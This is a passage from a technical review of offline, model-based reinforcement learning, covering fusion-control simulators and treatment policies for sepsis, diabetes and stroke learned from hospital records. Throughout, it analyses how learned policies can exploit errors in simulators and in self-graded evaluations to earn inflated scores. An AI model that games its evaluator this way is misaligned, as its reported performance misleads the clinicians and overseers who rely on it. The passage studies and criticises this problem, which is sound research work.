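The same controller, with random disturbances added to its voltages, generated four data sets. D1 kept the plasma's physical properties and the target current fixed. D2 varied four physical properties, including electrical conductivity. D3 varied the target current, which moved from 495 kiloamperes (kA) to a value between 200 and 700 kA. D4 varied both the physical properties and the target current. The team trained four networks on each data set, using 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 runs, which made 16 simulators. Each predicts 19 quantities a millisecond ahead from the previous 30 milliseconds and the coil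 voltages.

Shi and colleagues then tested every simulator on new runs of all four kinds, feeding each simulator's predictions back in as inputs. More data steadily improved D4, whose average error fell from 0.528 to 0.381. For D1, more data reduced the error on runs of its own kind from 0.345 to 0.135 but increased the error on the other three kinds from 0.960 to 1.060. A developer who tested D1 only on runs like its training data would have missed that increase.

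Next, they trained policies in the four simulators that had learned from 5,000 runs and transferred the policies to FGE without further training. They tested each policy under six conditions, combining target currents of 400, 500 and 600 kA with standard or altered physics. A full run lasted 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

| What the training data varied | Average prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of run reached | Last step of worst run | Runs completed after training with action noise |
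|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 150 | 0 of 6 |
| D2: physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 377 | 3 of 6 |
| D3: target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 273 | 1 of 6 |
| D4: both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 173 | 1 of 6 |

D4 had by far the lowest prediction error of the simulators, but the policy trained in it ranked third by the average share of a run it lasted. Among D2, D3 and D4, the more accurate the simulator, the shorter its policy lasted on average. The number of completed runs doesn't show this difference, because all three policies completed five.

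D2's success is particularly surprising because its data contained no changes in target current, which the test required. On runs with such changes under standard physics, its prediction error was 1.400, compared with 0.172 for D4. Performance inside the learned simulators was also a poor guide to how long a policy would last in FGE. All four policies completed a run in the learned simulators, where those of D2 and D3 drifted furthest from the target current, yet these two lasted longest in FGE.

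The simulator with the highest prediction error also produced the worst policy, so prediction error had some value as a guide. But the evidence for the ranking of the other three is weak. Each of their policies failed once, so the order depends on when three individual runs ended. Shi and colleagues trained one policy per simulator and ran it once per condition, and a different random seed might have changed the order. All five failures in ordinary training occurred under standard physics rather than altered physics, the opposite of what one would expect, so chance may have played a large part. The comparison of data sets is also flawed because the networks for D2 and D4 received the physical properties as extra inputs and the other two did not.

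The effect of action noise was much larger. Shi and colleagues trained a second policy in each simulator with random disturbances added to its actions, a common way of making controllers more robust. These policies completed 5 of 24 runs, compared with 19 of 24 for the ordinary ones, and they never completed a run that the ordinary policy had failed. The average run length fell from 373 to 208 steps. The noise may have pushed the policies into states that the simulators predicted badly, so the policies learned from wrong predictions. All six noise-trained runs for D1, the narrowest data set, ended within 33 steps, which fits this explanation. But the experiment can't confirm the explanation, and only one noise setting was tested.

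### One patient's simulator or everyone's

Patients differ from one another more than two discharges of the same machine do, so a simulator fitted to the average patient may be wrong for the one being treated. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators of individual patients, clusters of similar patients and whole populations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team built 770 individual simulators, each from one patient's record in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They then built the cluster and population simulators, leaving out 70 patients for testing. These simulators learned from data that the individual ones generated, so they can inherit their errors.

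For one test patient, Wang and colleagues ran all three simulators for 130 hours and compared the results with the patient's record. The normalised squared error was 0.314 for the individual simulator, 0.784 for the cluster simulator and 0.846 for the population simulator. On the usual definition, a simulator that always predicted the average would score 1, so the population simulator was only slightly better than that. The individual simulator had an unfair advantage because it had trained on the same 130 hours. When they trained it on only the first 70% of the record, it still captured the main trends in the rest.

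They also trained policies at each level, with the aim of lowering the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure on which higher is worse. These are the results for treatment at fixed intervals:

| Policy trained on | SOFA after 96 hours | Patients with lower SOFA than under the population policy | Time with lactate in the safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual patient | 5.63 | 91.4% | 97.5% |
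| The patient's cluster | 6.61 | 71.4% | 91.5% |
| The population | 7.34 | – | 89.2% |

Wang and colleagues tested all three policies on the individual patient's simulator, in which the individual policy had trained. They argue that the differences can't come from simulator accuracy, since all three policies were tested on the same simulator. But if the individual policy had learned to exploit an error in that simulator, the same error would have raised its test score. Part of its lead could therefore come from exploitation, and the study has no outside reference like FGE to show how much.

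Neither the cluster policy nor the population policy trained in the test simulator, so the comparison between them is fairer. But Wang and colleagues used the test patient's own simulator to choose the cluster, and a newly admitted patient has no record for building one. The cluster policy also wasn't better on every measure. When policies could choose the time between treatments, it still achieved a lower SOFA score than the population policy but kept lactate in the safe range slightly less of the time (88.4% against 89.4%).

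### A simulated reward and a simulated test

The decision-support tool of Qin and colleagues was even further removed from real patients. It scores its policies in an environment made up of its own state and outcome networks, and it learned from the records of 10,000 artificial patients generated by a program its developers wrote.

The chosen policy had an average return of 37.73, and the three closest alternatives scored between 36.70 and 37.51. These gaps are tiny compared with the standard deviations of about 11, and errors in the simulated environment could easily produce larger ones. The outcome network explained 89% of the variation in outcomes overall but only 67% for placebo. The squared error of the state predictions grew about 13-fold over five steps, so the typical error grew 3.6-fold, and a simulated patient's history could last 50 steps.

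The simulator never changes any variable by more than 5% of its range in one step. This limit keeps rollouts stable, but it also means the simulator can't produce a sudden collapse, so a policy trained in it can't learn to prevent one.

Qin and colleagues could have scored the policies in the program that generated the patients, as Shi and colleagues did with FGE. This would have shown how much of the return came from errors in the networks, though not whether the treatments work in people. Qin and colleagues list reliance on the simulator's fidelity as a limitation.

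### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest defence is to stop each simulation before the errors build up. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each rollout from a recorded state, simulate a few steps, and store the results for training. In the amplifying example above, stopping after five steps limits the error to 0.61 instead of 5.73. The paper's method learned from less real data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best methods without a model. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed entirely.

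That method kept collecting real data as it learned, which could expose the model's mistakes. A policy trained only on old records doesn't get this correction. Short rollouts also miss late consequences. If a dose causes harm after 20 hours and the rollout stops after five, the critic has to estimate what happens in the remaining 15.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested methods that combine short rollouts with penalties for uncertain predictions, replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics. The methods failed completely on most tasks, even though removing prediction errors should have helped them. The paper traces the failure to states that appear only at the end of a rollout. The critic's training uses its value estimates for these states but no data on what happens after them, so overestimates go uncorrected and spread back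 to earlier steps. Longer rollouts leave fewer such states but give prediction errors more time to grow.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Another defence lets the policy go anywhere in the simulator but makes doubtful places unattractive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u

Here u measures how uncertain the simulator is about the result of an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that if u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, and λ is large enough, the total penalised reward in the simulator can't exceed the total reward in reality. Raising the penalised total therefore raises a lower bound on the real one. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 cancels almost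 all of the maximum reward for a step.

Nobody knows the true error everywhere, so MOPO estimates it with an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network predicts the next state and how much that state could vary, and u is the largest variation any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee, and they leave the user to choose λ.

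Tests of the penalty used three simulated robots with four data sets each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The penalty improved on Janner and colleagues' method in 11 of the 12 cases and raised the average score from 23.5 to 36.7. Without the penalty, training in the simulator did slightly worse on average than imitating the recorded behaviour, which needs no simulator and scored 25.1. In the one exception, a hopping robot with partly expert data, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitation scored 111.9. The results varied a lot between training runs.

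MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses disagreement instead. Four networks each predict the next state, and the program measures the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated run jumps to a halt state with a large negative reward and stays there. With this safeguard, performance rose steadily rather than rising and then falling as before, and a policy's score in the simulator never greatly exceeded its real score. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same measure to cut rollouts short, and its experiments confirmed that the method needed this protection.

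The right size for the penalty is hard to find without testing policies on the real system, because disagreement can greatly understate the error. Singh examined the released version of the robot simulator from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which uses disagreement among five networks as a penalty of this kind. The disagreement ranked predictions well by reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error over 100 steps. But to match the actual errors, it would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger over 100 steps and 42 times larger over 368. Because the shortfall grows with the length of the rollout, no single value of λ can correct it at every length.

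Singh traced part of the growth to how the program combines predictions. After each step, it averages the five networks' predictions and gives every network this average as its next input, so they never drift apart. Letting each network continue from its own predictions closed much of the gap. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much harm the undersized penalty does.

### When all the networks make the same mistake

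Suppose five networks predict that a dose will leave glucose at 109, 110, 110, 110 and 111, but the true result is 60. The predictions barely differ, so MOReL would treat the situation as familiar, a disagreement penalty would be close to zero, and the policy would learn to give the dose with either method.

Networks that learn from the same records can easily make the same errors. If the records contain few patients who are unusually sensitive to insulin, every network will underestimate the drop in blood glucose. In the robot simulator that Singh tested, the networks also share 89% of their parameters, which is another reason for their errors to match. Training five fully separate networks roughly halved the ratio of error to disagreement, but the errors were still too large for the disagreement to explain.

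Each network's error can be split into a part shared by all the networks and an individual part. Subtracting one network's prediction from another's removes the shared part, so disagreement between networks depends only on the individual parts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works this out for groups of models that judge answers and concludes that disagreement can't reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. The same algebra applies to learned simulators.

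Qin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much error the networks share. Averaging their five networks lowered the squared error from 0.01556 to 0.01527, or by 1.9%. For squared error, the improvement over a typical network equals the average squared difference between the networks' predictions and their mean. If the first figure is the error of a typical network, then taking square roots shows that the networks differed from their mean by about 0.017, while the mean itself was wrong by about 0.124, seven times as much. Some of that error is random noise that no network could predict, but the five networks share the rest, so averaging them would not remove it.

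### Training against the worst plausible simulator

Designers can train the simulator against the policy instead of measuring uncertainty and subtracting it. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one version, ROMBRL, which first fits a simulator to the records. Training then adjusts the policy to earn more reward and the simulator to give it less, while limiting how far the simulator's predictions for the recorded situations can move from the original fit.

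The simulator has little room to change its predictions where the records contain many examples, but it can predict much worse outcomes where examples are few, so the policy learns not to count on good outcomes there. This could help with the dose that all five networks misjudged. If such doses are rare in the records, the simulator can lower its predicted glucose from 110 towards 60 without breaking the limit, even though the networks in an ensemble would agree with each other. It wouldn't help if the records were consistently wrong. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues prove assumes that the true dynamics lie within the limit and that the records cover the situations a good policy would meet.

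The policy also takes into account how the simulator will respond to its next change. An earlier method, RAMBO, lacks this step and updates the policy and the simulator in turn. Chen and colleagues compared both with MOBILE, which uses an uncertainty penalty, on nine robot tasks, with and without random noise in the robots' movements:

| Method | Average score without noise | Average score with noise |
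|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scored about three points lower in the ideal case but eight points higher with noise. RAMBO lost a fifth of its score, so an adversarial simulator doesn't guarantee robustness by itself. The designer also has to choose how far the simulator may move. Chen and colleagues found that the best limit depends on the size of the disturbances the policy will meet, which the designer may not know in advance.

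Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three tokamak tasks, such as keeping plasma density on target. ROMBRL had the smallest average tracking error, at 47.1. CQL, which trains without a simulator, came second at 68.3, far ahead of MOBILE at 155.5 and RAMBO at 167.6. The researchers ran these tests on networks trained on data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, rather than on a real tokamak. They used the same networks to generate the training records and to score the finished policies, so a policy could have learned to exploit the networks' errors and still done well in the test.

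## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Shi and colleagues could test their fusion policies in a physics simulator. Most diseases have no such simulator, so researchers judge a treatment policy from the records of patients whose doctors made different choices. Sepsis in intensive care is the usual test case, because it kills many people and the best doses are uncertain. Since 2018, many learned policies have scored better than doctors on such records. But the scores depend so heavily on how researchers calculate them that they don't yet show any policy would save lives.

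### What the records leave out

A patient's record contains the outcome of the treatment they received, but not what would have happened under a different one. A reward model has to estimate that from the records of other patients, who may have differed in ways that affected both their treatment and their outcome. This problem, called confounding, often arises because doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients.

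Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and a drug that cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both groups. Doctors give the drug to 10% of the mildly ill and 90% of the severely ill.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 4 of 50 (8%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 180 of 450 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All patients | 184 of 500 (36.8%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |

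A reward model that has no information about severity learns the mortality rates in the bottom row. If doctors treat the next 1,000 patients in the same way, its predictions will be right on average for both treated and untreated patients. But a policy trained on these predictions would never give the drug. The model predicts that this policy would lower mortality from 25.4% to 14%, but mortality would actually rise to 30%, an extra 46 deaths per 1,000 patients.

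Adding severity to the records lets the model compare patients within each row, where the drug's benefit is visible. However, only 50 severely ill patients went without the drug, and with groups of this size there is about a 9% chance that the drug would appear to harm the severely ill. Doctors also act on things that nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every such factor.

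The records can also be incomplete for reasons related to the outcome. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) found that about 72% of the sepsis patients in its data lacked a full treatment record for the period studied, mostly because they had left intensive care early.

### Three ways to grade a policy without using it

The Duke researchers used off-policy evaluation to rank brain-stimulation policies. The drug example can be used to test the main methods, because the true mortality if the drug is never given is known to be 30%.

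The *model-based estimate* averages the returns that a model predicts for the new policy:

estimate = average of V̂(first state) over all patients

The predicted return V̂ can come from rollouts in a learned simulator. It can also come from fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a new Q function for the finished policy towards this target:

target = reward + γ × Q̂(next state, the policy's action there)

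Because the policy is fixed, the target doesn't take a maximum over noisy estimates, which removes one source of overestimation. The estimate's accuracy still depends on the model's. For example, a model that leaves out severity predicts 14% mortality for never giving the drug.

*Importance weighting* uses real outcomes, and gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen:

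w = product over all decisions of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ doctors' probability of it)

estimate = (1/N) × sum of w × return over all N patients

An untreated severely ill patient has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, because doctors withheld the drug from only one in ten severely ill patients. An untreated mildly ill patient has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and every treated patient has a weight of 0. The weighted deaths are 25 × 10 + 45 × 1.11 = 300 per 1,000 patients, or 30%, which is correct. If the records omit severity, doctors appear to withhold the drug from half of all patients at random. Every untreated patient has a weight of 2, and the estimate is 14% again.

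Even with perfect records, importance weighting breaks down over long treatments. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, the chance that they follow a policy through 13 decisions is 1 in 8,192. A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it in small samples. The effective sample size shows how many patients the result really depends on:

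effective sample size = (sum of w)² ÷ (sum of w²)

In the example it is 180, although 500 patients went untreated.

The *doubly robust estimate* starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted real outcomes to correct it. For a single decision:

estimate = average of [V̂(s) + w × (r − Q̂(s, a))]

Suppose the model predicts 14% mortality without accounting for severity, but the weights are correct. Untreated patients died 36 percentage points more often than predicted if severely ill, and 4 points less often if mildly ill. After weighting, these differences add 16 points to the estimate, raising it to 30%. The method is right on average if either the model or the weights are correct. If neither accounts for severity, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 14%. The method also cannot correct predictions for treatments that no recorded patient received. For longer treatments,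 the same correction applies at every step.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The team developed it on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III. They assigned each four-hour stretch of a patient's record to one of 750 states and divided the possible doses into 25 actions. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived to 90 days and minus 100 if the patient died.

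The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another and used the counts to build a simple simulator, in which they could calculate the best policy exactly. They repeated this with 500 different groupings of the records, kept the policy with the best lower confidence bound on held-out patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a median value of 84.5 in those hospitals, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8% without discounting and less with it, while the recorded hospital mortality was 16.4%. Halving sepsis deaths just by adjusting fluids and vasopressors would be an extraordinary result, especially since, according to the paper, efforts to find new sepsis treatments had uniformly failed for a decade or more. The team also found that mortality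 was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended.

### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues had tested the same kind of evaluation on sepsis records a few months earlier and raised doubts about it. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under a learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with a typical stay of 13. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

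One weighted estimate ranked a policy of never treating anyone above every other policy tested. The weighting left only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were at low risk to begin with. The model-based estimate varied much less but was far too optimistic. It put the learned policy's value at about 70, but the value would be only about 50 after discounting if every patient survived. To reach 70, all of them would also have had to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. A doubly robust estimate also favoured the learned policy, but the possible advantage disappeared in an estimate that used no model.

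Gottesman and colleagues also challenged the use of matching doses as evidence that a policy works. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and found that mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But the curve had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the recommendations of any policy that mostly favors small doses will seem to match what survivors received.

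The grouping into states was also unstable. In a version with 100 states, restarting the clustering program from a different random point produced policies that agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (February 2019) that the AI Clinician's results had the same warning sign. A policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They rebuilt the method with hourly steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. The best version again scored well above the doctors, but it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

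They argued that importance weighting can favor a policy over doctors by discounting difficult cases. If a patient dies despite good care and the policy would have recommended different treatment, the death has almost no weight in the policy's score but counts fully in the doctors' score.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter and colleagues had used different patients and a different model, and that one patient proves little. Both objections are fair. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflected only the healthiest patients, but denied that their own policy's score did, because the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This makes a bias towards untreated patients unlikely, but doesn't exclude other biases, such as the one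 towards short stays that Gottesman and colleagues found.

The reply also states that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. That threshold is low for importance weighting. If a policy always recommends an action that doctors choose 5% of the time, each match multiplies the patient's weight by 20, and three matches in a row multiply it by 8,000.

To show that the simulator was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues generated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But the reward model without severity would also pass this test, because it predicts mortality exactly, at 25.4%, as long as doctors treat patients as before. Once they stop giving the drug, it underestimates mortality by 16 percentage points. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation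 is very difficult, and wrote that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

### Early neural simulators of sepsis

Other researchers replaced the table of 750 states with neural networks. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) trained networks to predict how a patient's readings would change over the next four hours. The network with the lowest average error made poor predictions at the start of a patient's stay, so they chose one whose average error was 40% higher. Its rollouts sometimes followed the trend in organ failure, but became less accurate as they got longer.

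Researchers trained a policy on ten-step rollouts, then combined it with the doctors' policy in a way that depended on how ill the patient was. The doctors' average return in the records was 9.90.

| Mild cases | Moderate cases | Severe cases | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Doctors | Doctors | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
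| Doctors | Learned | Doctors | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| Learned | Doctors | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |

The model-based estimate showed practically no difference between the policies, while the other two showed large ones. Raghu and colleagues concluded that using the learned policy only for moderate cases might improve care, because two of the three methods supported it. But both of those methods use importance weights, so an error in the weights would affect both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

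In *Sepsis World Model*, Kiani, Wang and Xu (2019) built a complete practice environment, with separate networks to predict the patient's next state, the end of the stay and whether the patient survived. The survival network was 87% accurate. In Raghu and colleagues' cohort from the same database, 87% of patients survived, so if the two cohorts were similar, a program that always predicted survival would have done equally well.

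When Kiani and colleagues rewarded only survival, the trained policy chose nearly the same action every time, and its simulated patients had unrealistically short stays. Penalising large doses made the choices even less varied. Rewarding improvements in organ failure and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, made the doses more realistic, but the stays were still too short. The researchers suspected that the network predicting the end of a stay was overfitted, a problem that changing the reward would not fix.

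### When a policy's own model grades it

In the drug example, the policy would also score very well if it were evaluated with the model used to train it. That model predicts that never giving the drug will raise survival by 11.4 points, but survival would actually fall by 4.6. A policy that always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward will score well under the model that made the predictions, whether or not they are correct.

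Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses a grade of this kind to evaluate a method that lowers the reward for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. The grade is how much higher the sepsis policy's own Q function rates the policy's actions than the doctors' actions. It was 0.0138 with the new method and −0.0169 with the standard one. A positive grade shows only that the policy chooses actions its own Q function rates more highly, though Wanjari interprets it as a sign that the policy makes better decisions than the doctors.

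Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry. Across about 450 training runs, the policies' own Q functions gave estimates of their value 5 to 131 times as large as independent estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites earlier work in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies well, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the policies' own estimates.

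A separately trained evaluator can still be biased by confounding in the records. Rhee's reward was based mainly on a disability score three months after the stroke, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. The improvement over the doctors, estimated by fitted Q-evaluation, was 0.0069 (p = 0.048), and 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) with an added penalty for early deterioration. The second result also passed a standard check of how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for it.

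Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. With the same adjustment to the deterioration penalty, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. For disability after one year, the improvement fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

If the estimates were exact, subtracting a prediction made before treatment couldn't change the gap between two policies, because both start with the same patients. The one-year gain disappeared after this subtraction, which suggests that it came from errors in the estimate, such as leftover confounding, rather than from better treatment. The adjustment can also remove some of a drug's real effect, but Rhee puts this loss at no more than about 27%, too little to explain why the three-month result fell by three-quarters.

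Importance weighting would not have resolved the question, because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the number of patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a similar case from November 2026. For one learned policy, a single patient accounted for 499.9 of a total weight of 500, so the importance-weighted estimate was essentially that patient's outcome.

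### MedDreamer and medR

Two recent systems from the National University of Singapore depend on these methods. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward formula written by people. For sepsis, the formula scores changes in organ failure and lactate, and for patients on a ventilator, it scores whether oxygen and blood pressure are within set ranges. It also gives a large reward for survival or a penalty for death. A network learns to predict this reward from the simulator's internal state. The policy trains first on real histories extended by a few imagined steps, and then on imagined histories alone, where both the states and the rewards are predicted.

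MedDreamer also uses the time since each measurement. Staff tend to test patients more often when worried about them, so these intervals may reflect some of the severity that the readings don't capture. Using them could reduce confounding, but nobody can tell from the records how much remains.

The paper gives reductions in mortality of 11.19% for sepsis and 5.83% for ventilation compared with doctors, while the survey *World Models* (2026) gives relative reductions of 20.9% and 16.0%. The two sets of figures are unlikely to be the same results in different units, because a fall of 11.19 percentage points would be a 20.9% reduction only if more than half of the sepsis patients had been dying. They may come from different versions of the paper. Both sets are estimates from old records, and no patient received the treatment the policy recommended.

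In medR, a language model writes the reward. It receives summary statistics on the available measurements, picks the important ones (which clinicians then check), and writes several candidate reward functions as computer code. Each has this form:

reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λ × amount of treatment

Here Φ is a health score that is higher when readings are normal and recent, and shrinks as the stay goes on. The first two terms resemble potential-based shaping, which designers can add to another reward without changing the best policy. medR has no other reward for survival, so after the intermediate scores cancel, the total is the discounted final health score minus the starting score and the penalty for treatment.

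Under Xu and colleagues' formula, the policy receives the same total reward for two patients who start and finish with the same readings after equally long stays and equal treatment, even if one was stable throughout and the other was in danger for two days. Stabilising a patient early increases the total only if it also leads to a shorter stay, less treatment or a better final state, although Xu and colleagues argue that the shrinking health score forces the policy to stabilise patients early.

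They choose among the candidates using three scores, which measure how well the total reward correlates with survival and stable organ function, with up-to-date measurements, and with improvement per unit of treatment. They later use the same three scores to show that the full design beats versions with parts removed. Because they selected the reward for doing well on these scores, the comparison is not independent evidence that it leads to better treatment.

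To compare the policies, they used weighted importance sampling with a reward generated by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1:

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained only on survival | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| medR with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues describe medR's results as 77%, 67% and 60% better than the doctors'. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the scale. Adding 100 points to every sepsis score would change the improvement from 77% to 93%, even though the gap between medR's score and the doctors' would stay the same.

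Using a different language model for the final test is better than grading medR with its own reward, but the two models may score treatments by similar criteria. If both give higher scores for normal readings and small doses, the test favours medR over a policy trained only on survival. Scoring every policy on recorded survival as well would show whether medR's advantage depends on the judge. For dialysis, there was hardly any advantage, as the two scores differed by 0.2 points and each had a confidence interval more than 30 points wide.

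The sepsis result has a much narrower interval, from −13.1 to −11.6. But among survivors, medR's top-ranked combination of doses matched the doctors' choice in only 28% of the hourly steps. Over a stay of two or three days, almost no patient's treatment would match the policy throughout, so the effective sample size would be a better guide to the result's reliability than the interval.

### Fixed time steps

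Jeter and colleagues' objection to four-hour steps now has experimental support, though from insulin dosing rather than sepsis. If a patient's blood pressure drops and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within four hours, the averaged record may show the drug being given to someone with normal blood pressure. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measured such distortions in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin drips.

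Staff usually responded to high glucose within about 15 minutes. Suppose a reading at 9:05 is high and a nurse increases the insulin at 9:20. If the data are grouped into four-hour steps, such as 8:00 to 12:00, the method that recent research recommends pairs the higher dose with the average glucose from before 8:00 and treats the 9:05 reading as if it came after the dose, so the insulin appears to have caused the high glucose. Even with one-hour steps, such reversals affected more than 70% of the cases in which staff had responded to an abnormal reading, and they were more common with longer steps. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

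The researchers then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, using 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. A competent but imperfect policy stood in for the doctor, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three offline algorithms on the original data and on regrouped versions, running each combination 50 times, and tested the learned policies on the virtual patients.

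Two of the algorithms were meant to improve on the simulated doctor, and both clearly did so with the original timing. With four-hour steps, every algorithm did worse than the simulated doctor, and performance was up to 60% lower than with the original data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the regrouped data still predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the simulated doctor's for policies whose actual returns were no higher than the doctor's.

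The random intervals may have exaggerated the damage, because real doctors check unstable patients more often. Still, 43 of 50 healthcare studies the researchers reviewed had regrouped their data into fixed steps, and 45 had evaluated their policies only on past records. Only three had tested a policy in a prospective human trial, one of them for insulin dosing.

On the original data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted the policies' real performance fairly accurately. But the training data included all the information the simulated doctor used to make decisions, and the data set contained 10 million steps. Hospital data sets are much smaller, and real doctors respond to things that the records don't contain.

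## Tests on patients and fusion machines

Most treatment policies learned from hospital records have never been tested on patients. A few policies trained on a model's predictions have been tested in a diabetes ward and on a fusion machine, where instruments recorded the results. These tests are the strongest evidence that the method can work, but they are few, short and closely supervised, and in several of them something other than the predicted rewards could explain the good result.

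### An insulin policy trained on a model of patients

RL-DITR recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to its own insulin. Wang, Liu and colleagues developed it using the records of 12,981 patients from two Shanghai hospitals, covering 119,941 days of treatment (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). They divided each day into seven points: before and after each meal, and at bedtime.

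The system has two main parts. The patient model reads a patient's history and a proposed dose, then predicts the next glucose value and the reward. The policy chooses the doses, from 1 to 40 units. The reward depends on the glucose value g in mg/dL:

reward = −1 if g is below 70

reward = 1 − min(risk, 15.5) / 7.75 otherwise

risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The version above is almost certainly the one the team used, because the published formula has one bracket in a different place, which would make the reward −1 at every realistic glucose level. The reward is highest, at 1, when glucose is 112 mg/dL, or 6.2 mmol/L in the trial's units (1 mmol/L equals 18 mg/dL). It falls to 0 at the edges of the target range, 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L, and is −1 for any value below that range or above about 12.1 mmol/L. A mild low of 3.8 mmol/L therefore gets the same reward as a life-threatening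 2.0, so training on this formula does nothing extra to prevent the more dangerous low.

The patient model predicted glucose up to a day ahead, with an average error of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test set and 2.28 in the external one, about a third of the width of the target range. If the model predicts 6.0 and the patient's glucose turns out to be 2.13 lower, the predicted reward is 0.99 and the real one is −1.

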